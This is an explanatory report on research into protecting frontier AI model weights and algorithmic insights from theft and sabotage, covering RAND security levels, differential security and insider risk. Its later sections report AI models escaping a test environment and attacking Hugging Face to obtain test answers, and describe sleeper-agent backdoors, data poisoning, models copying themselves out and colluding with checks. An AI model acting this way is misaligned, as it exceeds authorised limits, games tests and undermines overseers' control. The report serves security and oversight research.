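# IAPS research on protecting frontier AI developers and model weights from theft

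## IAPS, model weights and the levels of security

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan US think tank that studies AI and national security. Some of its research is about securing frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. This research covers how to stop outsiders from stealing a model and how to stop people inside the company from leaking, sabotaging or misusing it.

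*Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* lists three areas of IAPS's work: access to advanced computing power, international strategy, and frontier security. The Frontier Security team works on autonomous AI in cyberattack and defence, AI security research, and preparedness for AI-related emergencies. IAPS's staff pages list Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, as the team's research director and Nick Yap as deputy director. Its researchers include Jam Kraprayoon, Matthew Mittelsteadt, Jan Wehner and Theo Bearman, who worked on AI policy in the UK government. According to IAPS's *Governance* page, the institute takes no money from for-profit organisations, which rules out funding from the AI companies it writes about.

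The team works on protecting developers, but more of the titles on IAPS's publication list deal with AI-enabled cyberattack and defence. These cover how to detect attacks by AI agents, how hospitals and public utilities could use AI to probe their own networks, and how to shape access to hacking-capable models so that defenders gain more than attackers. Four titles bear more directly on guarding models and catching insiders. One proposes a reporting standard for the risks of models that developers use internally, and another examines decoys that could expose AI agents taking unauthorised actions. The other two are memos on distillation attacks, in which a rival queries a model on a large scale without permission and trains another model on the answers.

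These reports and memos are the institute's formal research. The team's newsletter, *The Attack Surface*, carries the views of individual researchers, and in *Introducing The Attack Surface* the team warned that contributors might disagree with one another. Bearman's argument in the newsletter for stronger protection of unreleased models is therefore a personal view, not an IAPS position.

### What a thief would take

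Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US research organisation, explains why such a copy is so valuable. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and a stock of research results. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture, the arrangement of the model's parts, from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These prices are from 2024 and have changed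 since, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that the argument hardly depends on the exact figures. A developer also cannot take back a leaked model, and RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had already leaked.

A thief can also use a stolen model without the developer's supervision, which matters more as models become more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and web browser, without human help. Because of this hacking ability, Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered limited access through Project Glasswing.

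A decision of that kind holds only as long as the weights stay secure. This applies to public models too. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5 has the same weights as its invitation-only Mythos 5, but has broader filters that block dangerous requests. Those filters run separately from the weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would presumably have Mythos 5.

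Training data and algorithmic insights are also worth stealing. RAND gave training data less attention because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from vendors who can sell it to others. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are a more serious concern. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cited an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief who steals a training method must still build a model but, with enough chips, data and engineers, can use the method in every later model too.

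### RAND's attackers and security levels

IAPS's researchers use the security scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways to reach the weights or get a step closer to them. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. The list also includes bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment, picking up signals that leak from hardware and, in the most extreme case, military takeover.

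The experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. Where a class scored above 1 on a method, RAND looked for a countermeasure and put it in the security level for that class. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

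RAND classes attackers by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences by security level (SL1 to SL5). The numbers match, so a system at SL3 can likely stop an attacker at OC3. Each security level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | A measure that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity besides the password |
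| 2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
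| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use |

Any office might have the measures at the bottom of the scale. A second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, means that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The limit on outgoing data at SL4, by contrast, is designed for an attacker who is already inside. Weights are very large files, so if the hardware let out only 100 kilobytes a second (an invented figure), a single terabyte would take almost four months to leave, and the security team would have that long to notice. But the developer's own staff and customers also need to get data out. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it very useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective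 and ruinous for legitimate work.

SL5 has a weaker definition than the other levels. RAND described it as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, and said that nobody could achieve it in 2024. Reaching it would take new hardware and probably help from national security agencies.

The scale is well supported at its lower levels. The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and RAND found real cases of the vast majority of the attack methods. They agreed less about the higher levels. Some experts thought that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores roughly represent the middle of expert opinion and are not measurements. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance, expressly not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. The scale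 also covers only theft. In *AI Integrity*, IAPS complained that sabotage of models, such as planting hidden behaviour during training, gets too little attention by comparison.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, drawing on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. They list 44 attack vectors, most carried over from the earlier list. Six are new, and these mostly exploit the fact that an idea, unlike a file of several terabytes, can be passed on in conversation. They include coaxing a researcher into talking, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. Workshop participants pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent. The main defence in the 2026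 report is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole of anything. As a result, researchers can talk less freely to their colleagues, and at the two highest levels the restrictions extend to travel and outside contacts.

### Where the developers stand

In *Closing the AI Security Gap* (May 2026), Bearman put the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, enough to protect against crime syndicates and insiders but not states. Bearman gave no assessment to support the figure, and some of the incidents described in the same post are hard to reconcile with it. In March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, on the day Project Glasswing began, an unauthorised group reportedly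 reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Nobody is reported to have taken weights in any of these cases, but RAND's list includes configuration monitoring and reviews of vendors' security at SL2, one level below Bearman's estimate.

Some evidence points the other way. Bearman noted that Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure, and that it limits outgoing data, though through the network rather than through hardware as SL4 requires. But RAND stressed that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since a thief needs only one way in. "Roughly SL3" is therefore best read as an informed guess about companies whose defences are uneven.

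Google has published the most explicit use of RAND's scale. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version of April 2026, recommends a minimum level for each dangerous capability a model might reach:

- For models that give serious help with cyberattacks, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", Google's own term for SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.
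- For models that substantially speed up AI research, it recommends SL3.
- For models that can fully replace Google's AI research teams at similar cost, it recommends SL4, with the proviso that the whole industry must adopt it.

Google conceded that states might want a model with strong hacking skills. It still set the lower level, arguing that automated defence would reduce the harm from a theft and that tighter security would slow innovation. Bearman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of model.

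These levels are recommendations. Google did not state which level it has reached, though it said its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. The framework also allows Google to judge a lower level adequate if, for example, it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google adopted RAND's goals without committing to RAND's concrete measures, so "SL3" at Google may not mean the same thing as "SL3" in the RAND report.

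Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does not assign the company a RAND level, although *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, reported that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry. In the roadmap, which it updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It hoped and expected that its present measures would remain sufficient, but declined to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Its plans point towards the upper end of RAND's scale. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.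 Its broadest goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which may be before it finishes those improvements.

OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Preparedness Framework*, as Bearman quoted it, requires additional security during development for models that have reached or are forecast to reach the company's "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI releases them. Bearman found the details vague or missing. There was some evidence that OpenAI was taking steps similar to Anthropic's, but not enough to place the company on RAND's scale.

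Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic publishes its roadmap with redactions, partly to avoid informing attackers, and shows the full text to its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps govern it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is over a hundred pages long, and its section on notable security controls takes up at most two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of that report, but its *Updated Review* covered the risks of automated research, not security. At Google, penetration testers attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, but the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

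Some of this secrecy is reasonable, and RAND accepted that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences. The harder problem is that the companies themselves may not know how secure they are. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, stated that nobody took model weights in a security incident that the company contained within 90 minutes of learning of it. That may well be right, but RAND noted that the most capable attackers usually go undetected for years, so a clean record is only weak evidence of security against states. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access.

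## Stronger security for unreleased models

Developers use their best models in-house before offering them to customers, and some IAPS researchers think these internal models need more protection than those already on sale. The term "internal models" covers unreleased models and released ones that a developer runs in-house with more capability, more access or fewer safeguards than customers get.

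Ashwin Acharya, an independent researcher, and Oscar Delaney of IAPS judged in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a July 2025 IAPS report, that the industry's security was likely insufficient against sophisticated attackers such as states. They wanted the industry to learn from the strict practices of nuclear and biological research. A month later, Delaney and Acharya (2025) made the case in their own names in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published online in AI Frontiers.

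### The case for guarding internal models

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. In August 2025 it had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it planned to hold back for months. Such delays are partly for safety testing, which Delaney and Acharya welcomed. But they expected developers to have a growing competitive motive too, because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product that rivals can buy. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also expected the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and wrote that governance of this internal use "appears absent".

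In the IAPS report *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) noted that the time models spend in-house had become shorter since GPT-4. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI may have used it for longer, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it.

Someone who steals a public model's weights catches up with what is already on the market. Delaney and Acharya argued that a state would have to steal an unreleased model to take the lead. They thought theft would appeal to US adversaries because a frontier training run cost close to $1 billion and required chips that US export controls are meant to keep from them.

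Theft and sabotage become even more dangerous once models help to build their successors. A thief would then get an automated researcher as well as a product, and could use it to build the next model. A sabotaged model could also corrupt its successor by writing training data or code for it. Delaney and Acharya cited a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. The researchers in these experiments controlled the training, so their results show what a saboteur with access could do, not how easily one could gain access.

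When Delaney and Acharya wrote, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, and the length of tasks it could complete at that rate was doubling about every seven months. Progress has since sped up. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Theo Bearman cited a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months.

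### What the known breaches show

Delaney and Acharya cited three incidents as evidence that the danger is real. In one, in 2023, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, but did not take model weights.

In January 2025, security researchers found a backdoor into the databases of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The discovery shows that a leading AI company can leave basic security gaps, but it is little evidence of how well American companies protect their models.

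In July 2025, a staffer of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Such access lets an outsider use a model but doesn't provide a copy of its weights. The leak is also awkward for Delaney and Acharya, who want the government to help companies with their security, because a government employee caused it.

None of these is a known theft of frontier weights by a state. The leak of a leading model that RAND knew of shows that weights can get out, but not that a state can take them from a company trying to guard them. Attacks on other targets are better evidence of what states can do. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney pointed to Chinese operations that breached Microsoft, the US State Department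 and American telecommunications companies. They did not report that the hackers took an AI model from any of them. The case for protecting internal models therefore rests on what states have done elsewhere and on the models' value.

### Would companies pay for this themselves?

Every developer has a reason to stop rivals from stealing its work. According to War on the Rocks (2025), AI companies, their lobbyists and some policymakers believe this incentive is strong enough to make heavy regulation unnecessary.

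Delaney and Acharya disagreed, arguing that strong security costs money and slows development, so a careless company may reach powerful AI before a careful one. Some security work benefits everyone, such as fixing bugs in widely used open-source software, and each company would rather leave it to the others. Security also takes years to build because every hardware component and software supplier has to meet the standard, so a company that starts after a serious breach may be too late.

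High cost alone does not make a market failure, though. A company that bore all the harm from a theft could weigh that harm against the cost of security and choose sensibly. But Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, argued in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only a fraction of the harm. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) also called the industry's underinvestment "a clear market failure", but this is not fully independent support, because it published Nevo's essay.

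Google's condition that the whole industry adopt SL4 fits the argument about competition. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios, wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of a recent model's training to allow for more security. This is evidence that companies will sacrifice something for security on their own, but the theory gives good reason to expect them to invest less in it than the public interest requires, especially against states.

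### Differential security

In May 2026, Bearman proposed "differential security", in which developers would jointly commit to identifying internal models that pose more risk than their leading public model and to protecting those models more strongly by default. The protection would increase with the risk, and even the lowest level would have to stop attackers at OC4, the standard operations of leading states. Bearman based this default on the precautionary principle, so developers would not need proof that a model is dangerous before protecting it more strongly.

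A developer would first need to know what it has. Bearman wanted an inventory that includes:

- infrastructure models, which developers build for internal work such as AI research or monitoring other models, and never expect to release;
- helpful-only models, which lack the built-in safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests;
- model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for instance by cheating on tasks or hiding their abilities, so that they can study the behaviour;
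- more permissive or more capable variants for sensitive fields, such as GPT-5.4 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to vetted cyber defenders.

The last group also includes models a developer has trained on dangerous material, such as biological data, to find out how harmful a released model could become in the wrong hands. Bearman suggested the inventory could later cover training data and algorithms too.

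Developers may never check whether some of these models have crossed a danger threshold. For example, a safety team might build a variant for one small experiment, with no plan to release it. Bearman therefore proposed automatically triaging every internal model to decide which ones need full evaluation and a risk assessment. Bearman warned that developers who use AI for the triage should guard against collusion between the AI and the models it checks.

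Suppose a developer has released a model that is good at finding software flaws but refuses to write attacks. Thirty members of its safety team use a helpful-only copy to measure how much harm the model could do. Delaney and colleagues' proposed reporting standard supplies a precise test for extra risk, which Bearman did not give. A system poses extra risk if it is more capable than anything the developer has released, has fewer safety features, or comes from a new training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Since the copy has fewer safety features, it would go on to evaluation and the risk assessment.

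| Bearman's question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Everything the released model can, and it writes attacks on request |
| Which internal systems can it reach? | Only a test environment |
| What could a thief do with it? | Attack software at once, without retraining the model first |
| What if an attacker tampered with it? | The safety team might get false results and misjudge the released model |
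| What if the model itself became an insider threat? | Little harm, as long as it cannot leave the test environment |
| How does it differ from the original? | It no longer refuses |

The copy poses more risk than the released model, so the developer protects it against OC4 attackers. Only thirty people use the copy, so the developer can isolate it without disrupting everyone else's work, which is much of the proposal's appeal. Bearman also saw the proposal as a way to try out stronger security before extending it to the whole company.

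The example also shows a weakness in this approach, because a thief who has a model's weights can train its safety measures away, as Delaney and colleagues noted. A state could ignore the well-guarded copy, steal the released model from a less secure system, and remove the refusals itself. Extra protection for the copy would still stop thieves without the skill or time to do that, and would make misuse by staff harder. The problem is clearer with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, so guarding only the restricted version would give almost no protection against theft.

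Differential security makes most sense for a model that is more capable than anything its developer has released, because thieves then have no less-protected substitute to steal. The reason for the extra protection is the damage a theft would cause, since Delaney and colleagues thought an internal model's weights were likely no easier to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic compare

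OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers unreleased models, but it ties the extra security to the "Critical" threshold rather than to a comparison with the company's leading public model. According to Bearman, a risky model could miss this protection because OpenAI never evaluated it, or because it was more dangerous than models at the lower "High" threshold without clearly being Critical. Under this rule, the helpful-only copy in the example would get extra protection only if it was Critical or on track to become so.

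An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills in November 2026 that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Strong models could then stay in-house for longer, which would make gaps in their protection matter more.

Anthropic is closer to the proposal in practice. Bearman credited its February 2026 Risk Report for publicly listing internal models, although Anthropic grouped them by model name, so variants of Claude Opus 4.6 appear under one heading. Bearman also wanted developers to identify the steps towards SL4 they can take now, set dates for them and report progress publicly. Anthropic's roadmap does part of this by setting dated goals, but it lacks the core of Bearman's proposal, a promise to stop OC4 attackers.

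### How much would a thief gain?

Stealing one of the best models may not be worth the trouble if an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is almost as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

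Stealing the best public model would save about three months compared with downloading Kimi. Stealing an internal model that was six weeks further ahead, as Mythos Preview was when Anthropic announced it, would save about four and a half months. With a six-month lead, like GPT-4's, the theft would save about nine months. These are rough estimates that assume steady progress, but the value of stealing an internal model depends heavily on how far ahead of release it is.

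That lead appeared to be large in late 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources were anonymous and did not quantify the gap, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

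This supports Delaney and Acharya's prediction that the gap could widen, though partly for a reason they had not stressed. They expected companies to hold models back to stay ahead of competitors, but Mills found staff debating whether to hold back models they could not make safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is close to Bearman's starting point.

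Raschka's figure, which comes from a general index, may also understate the gap in dangerous skills:

- AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported the gap in that title for the newer GLM-5.3. Barry's organisation, Epoch AI, found an average gap of four months across general capabilities from January to May 2026.
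- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

In hacking, a few months' lead can be enough to do serious damage. Bearman cited figures showing that the time from discovering a vulnerability to confirming a way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

Covino and Delaney answered the objection even though they thought Chinese AI lagged by only 7 to 10 months. A Chinese developer could train smaller, cheaper models on a stolen model's answers, and so benefit from American spending on chips that China cannot freely buy. It could also use the stolen model to speed up its own research. The first advantage is weaker for public models, because a rival can query those without stealing anything. The second depends on how much AI speeds up research. A few months'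 lead could grow if the effect is large, but otherwise a stolen model would lose most of its value as soon as open-weight models caught up.

### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Nevo estimated that full-scale data centres at SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, public-private partnerships would run them, and only vetted people with a need to be there could enter. Nevo proposed starting with small prototypes that can run models but not train them. The prototypes could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out after training to be critical to protect.

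Delaney and Acharya called SL5 prohibitively expensive for any single company, but that is less obvious now. A funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy, roughly the scale of spending Nevo had in mind. A valuation is not cash, but the industry has the money. Bearman did not estimate the cost of SL4, but wanted companies and the people who have grown rich from them to put some of that money into security research and share the results.

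Lost speed may be a bigger obstacle than money. Delaney and Acharya expected isolated networks to slow development, an effect that Anthropic's prototype environments are meant to measure. Nevo proposed developing the tools now, without necessarily using them all, so that the US could raise security quickly if models became critical to national security. This postpones most of the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. A company that put off isolation until its models could automate research would have to accept the slowdown just when speed mattered most.

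Stricter security would also burden staff. Delaney and Acharya feared that it would put off talented people used to Silicon Valley's openness. Bearman suggested that companies survey employees about what they could accept in a more secure workplace and design controls around the answers. Bearman also proposed counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working for the safety, security and threat intelligence teams, who work under great pressure.

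## Insider risk from staff, contractors and AI systems

Firewalls, passwords and locked doors keep strangers out, but an insider already has a login and a badge. Staff need access to models, code and training systems to do their jobs, so a theft can look like ordinary work until someone checks what happened to the files. Defences against insiders therefore have to work inside the network, by limiting what each person can reach, recording what people do, and requiring a second person's approval for the most sensitive actions.

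### What human insiders have done

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to prosecutors, he began stealing from the company three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages of confidential information, which prosecutors said described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, so this was a theft of know-how rather than model weights.

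Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Each of the remaining trade secret convictions carried up to ten years in prison, but the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

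So the case proves theft by an employee, but not spying for a state. It also suggests how loosely a large company can guard its documents. Poritz (2026) reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* that Ding's lawyer told the jury more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, and that some had no confidentiality notice. A defence lawyer had every reason to stress this, but if it is right, stronger defences at the edge of Google's network would not have prevented the theft.

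In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access and then used it regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the contractor was a member of the group. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond a vendor's systems, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had withheld the model because of what people might do with it, so unauthorised use was a serious failure even without a theft of weights. A developer's insiders include the staff of companies it hires, whom it may not vet or supervise itself.

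In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). No court has tested the charge. If it is true, the engineer was after ideas that researchers share in conversation, a concern raised in RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights.

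### IAPS's reporting standard

Delaney and colleagues' April 2026 report for IAPS sets out what developers should tell regulators about the risks of internal models. It covers two threats: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Either could sabotage AI research, help cause a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or copy the weights.

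The developer has to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model internally is acceptably safe. It does not have to show that there is no risk, only that internal use adds no meaningful risk to what publicly available AI already poses. Three questions decide when a report is due:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released? If not, the standard requires nothing new.
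2. Does the last safety case no longer hold? This is so if there has never been one, if the risk has grown, or if a serious incident took the developer by surprise. The developer then has 14 days to submit a new or updated case.
3. If the case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, a routine report is due, which may largely repeat the previous one.

The helpful-only copy that thirty safety researchers use in the earlier example has fewer safeguards than the released model and no safety case yet, so the developer must submit a full report. If three hundred more people later got access, the developer would have to submit a shorter update about that change. If the model gained a single new tool, the developer could wait to include it in the quarterly report.

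A 14-day reporting deadline is long for a model that may be used only internally for a matter of weeks. If the 14 days start when staff begin to use the model, a regulator might not have received the report on Mythos Preview until two weeks into the six weeks before its announcement.

Each safety case covers means (the ability to do harm, including covertly), motive (the inclination to do it) and opportunity (the chance to do it undetected). Delaney and colleagues listed many indicators for each, of which these are examples:

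| | AI system acting on its own | Employee or contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Share of software tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete | How much more the model helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour in "honeypot" tests, where the model seems to have an unwatched chance to act against its developer | Number of people flagged for concerning behaviour |
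| Opportunity | Share of known bad behaviour that automated monitors catch | Number of people who can reach the weights, or versions with fewer safeguards |

Delaney and colleagues wanted evidence on means, motive and opportunity in case one argument fails. They expected arguments that a model lacks the means to fail soonest, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity depend on controls that can break in unforeseen ways, so developers should keep testing those controls by attacking them. The researchers thought a model's motives would matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with broad access would have the means and the opportunity anyway.

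The indicators for employees and contractors go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing who gets access and how the company monitors and vets staff would help a malicious insider evade those measures. Companies rarely publish penetration test results for the same reason. This confidentiality would prevent outside researchers from comparing companies' defences. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that the standard's value depends on whether regulators can properly assess what they receive.

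### One report for three sets of rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical wording. Both require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. The EU's Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it, but it is more specific. Signatories must describe how they use a model and what security protects it, justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, and guard against insider threats, including models that steal or sabotage.

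The IAPS standard takes its quarterly schedule from the American laws, and its safety case is meant to supply the detailed justification that the Code requires. However, SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so a developer may have to send California a brief report on a model that the IAPS test would exclude. It is also unsettled how far the EU's AI Act, which the Code helps companies follow, applies to internal use. The annex on human insiders goes beyond current industry practice. Delaney and colleagues defended it on safety grounds, so a company could probably satisfy the American laws with much less.

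### What a developer's own report can miss

A developer that writes its own report can leave out embarrassing information. To make this harder, Delaney and colleagues propose requiring the developer to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions, explain any missing evidence and describe its test methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. A regulator could then at least see the gaps and ask about them.

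Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 Risk Report, which Delaney and colleagues quoted, that stopping sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This qualifies Bearman's estimate that frontier developers are at roughly SL3, the level at which RAND expects defences to stop insiders.

Some of the indicators could mislead even an honest company. Delaney and colleagues counted a low number of flagged staff as evidence of safety, if vetting is thorough and deterrence strong. But a company that hardly looks for suspicious behaviour will also flag few people, so the number means little unless the regulator knows how hard the company looked.

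The standard also leaves out harm that insiders do without using their access to internal models. A report that followed it could have omitted the documents Ding took, no matter how many employees could open them.

A weakness that the developer has not noticed is a harder problem. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment, with some safeguards reduced. The models, one of them unreleased, escaped it and attacked Hugging Face, the leading online repository of AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. In the IAPS memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien called this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

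Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, more than a week after the models had begun trying to get out. If OpenAI had filed a risk report in the meantime, it could in good faith have described the test environment as secure. Testing the controls by attacking them, as Delaney and colleagues recommended, might have exposed the weakness earlier, but only if the testers were at least as resourceful as the models.

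Covino and colleagues thought that state laws were unlikely to make OpenAI explain what went wrong. The incident probably fell below the laws' reporting thresholds, and a company that does have to report an incident need provide little more than a summary. They suggested that Congress ask OpenAI:

- whether it discovered the breach before or after Hugging Face did, and when it notified Hugging Face;
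- what rules it had for telling its leadership, the affected parties and the government, and whether it followed them;
- how long the models were outside, and what data they accessed, kept or exposed;
- why its safeguards did not promptly detect the escape;
- whether it uses the same models internally for other work.

They also wanted Congress to ask all frontier developers how often in the past year an internal model had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. The answers would allow comparison between companies, though each could count only the events it had noticed. The memo repeated the call for a common risk-reporting standard and also proposed standard rules on incident reports, a subject Delaney and colleagues had mostly left aside.

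### AI systems as insiders

In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Bearman warned that an internal model could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Delaney and colleagues used the term "insider threats" only for people, but they assessed models by the same criteria of means, motive and opportunity. The EU Code puts threats from people and models under one heading.

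AI models can pose insider risks similar to those from staff because of the access they are given. Developers use models to write and review code, run experiments and monitor security, and a model that automates AI research needs much the same access as an engineer. With that access, it could tamper with the training of its successor, as a disloyal engineer could. Many of the same defences work against both, including limits on access, activity logs and a second approval for sensitive actions.

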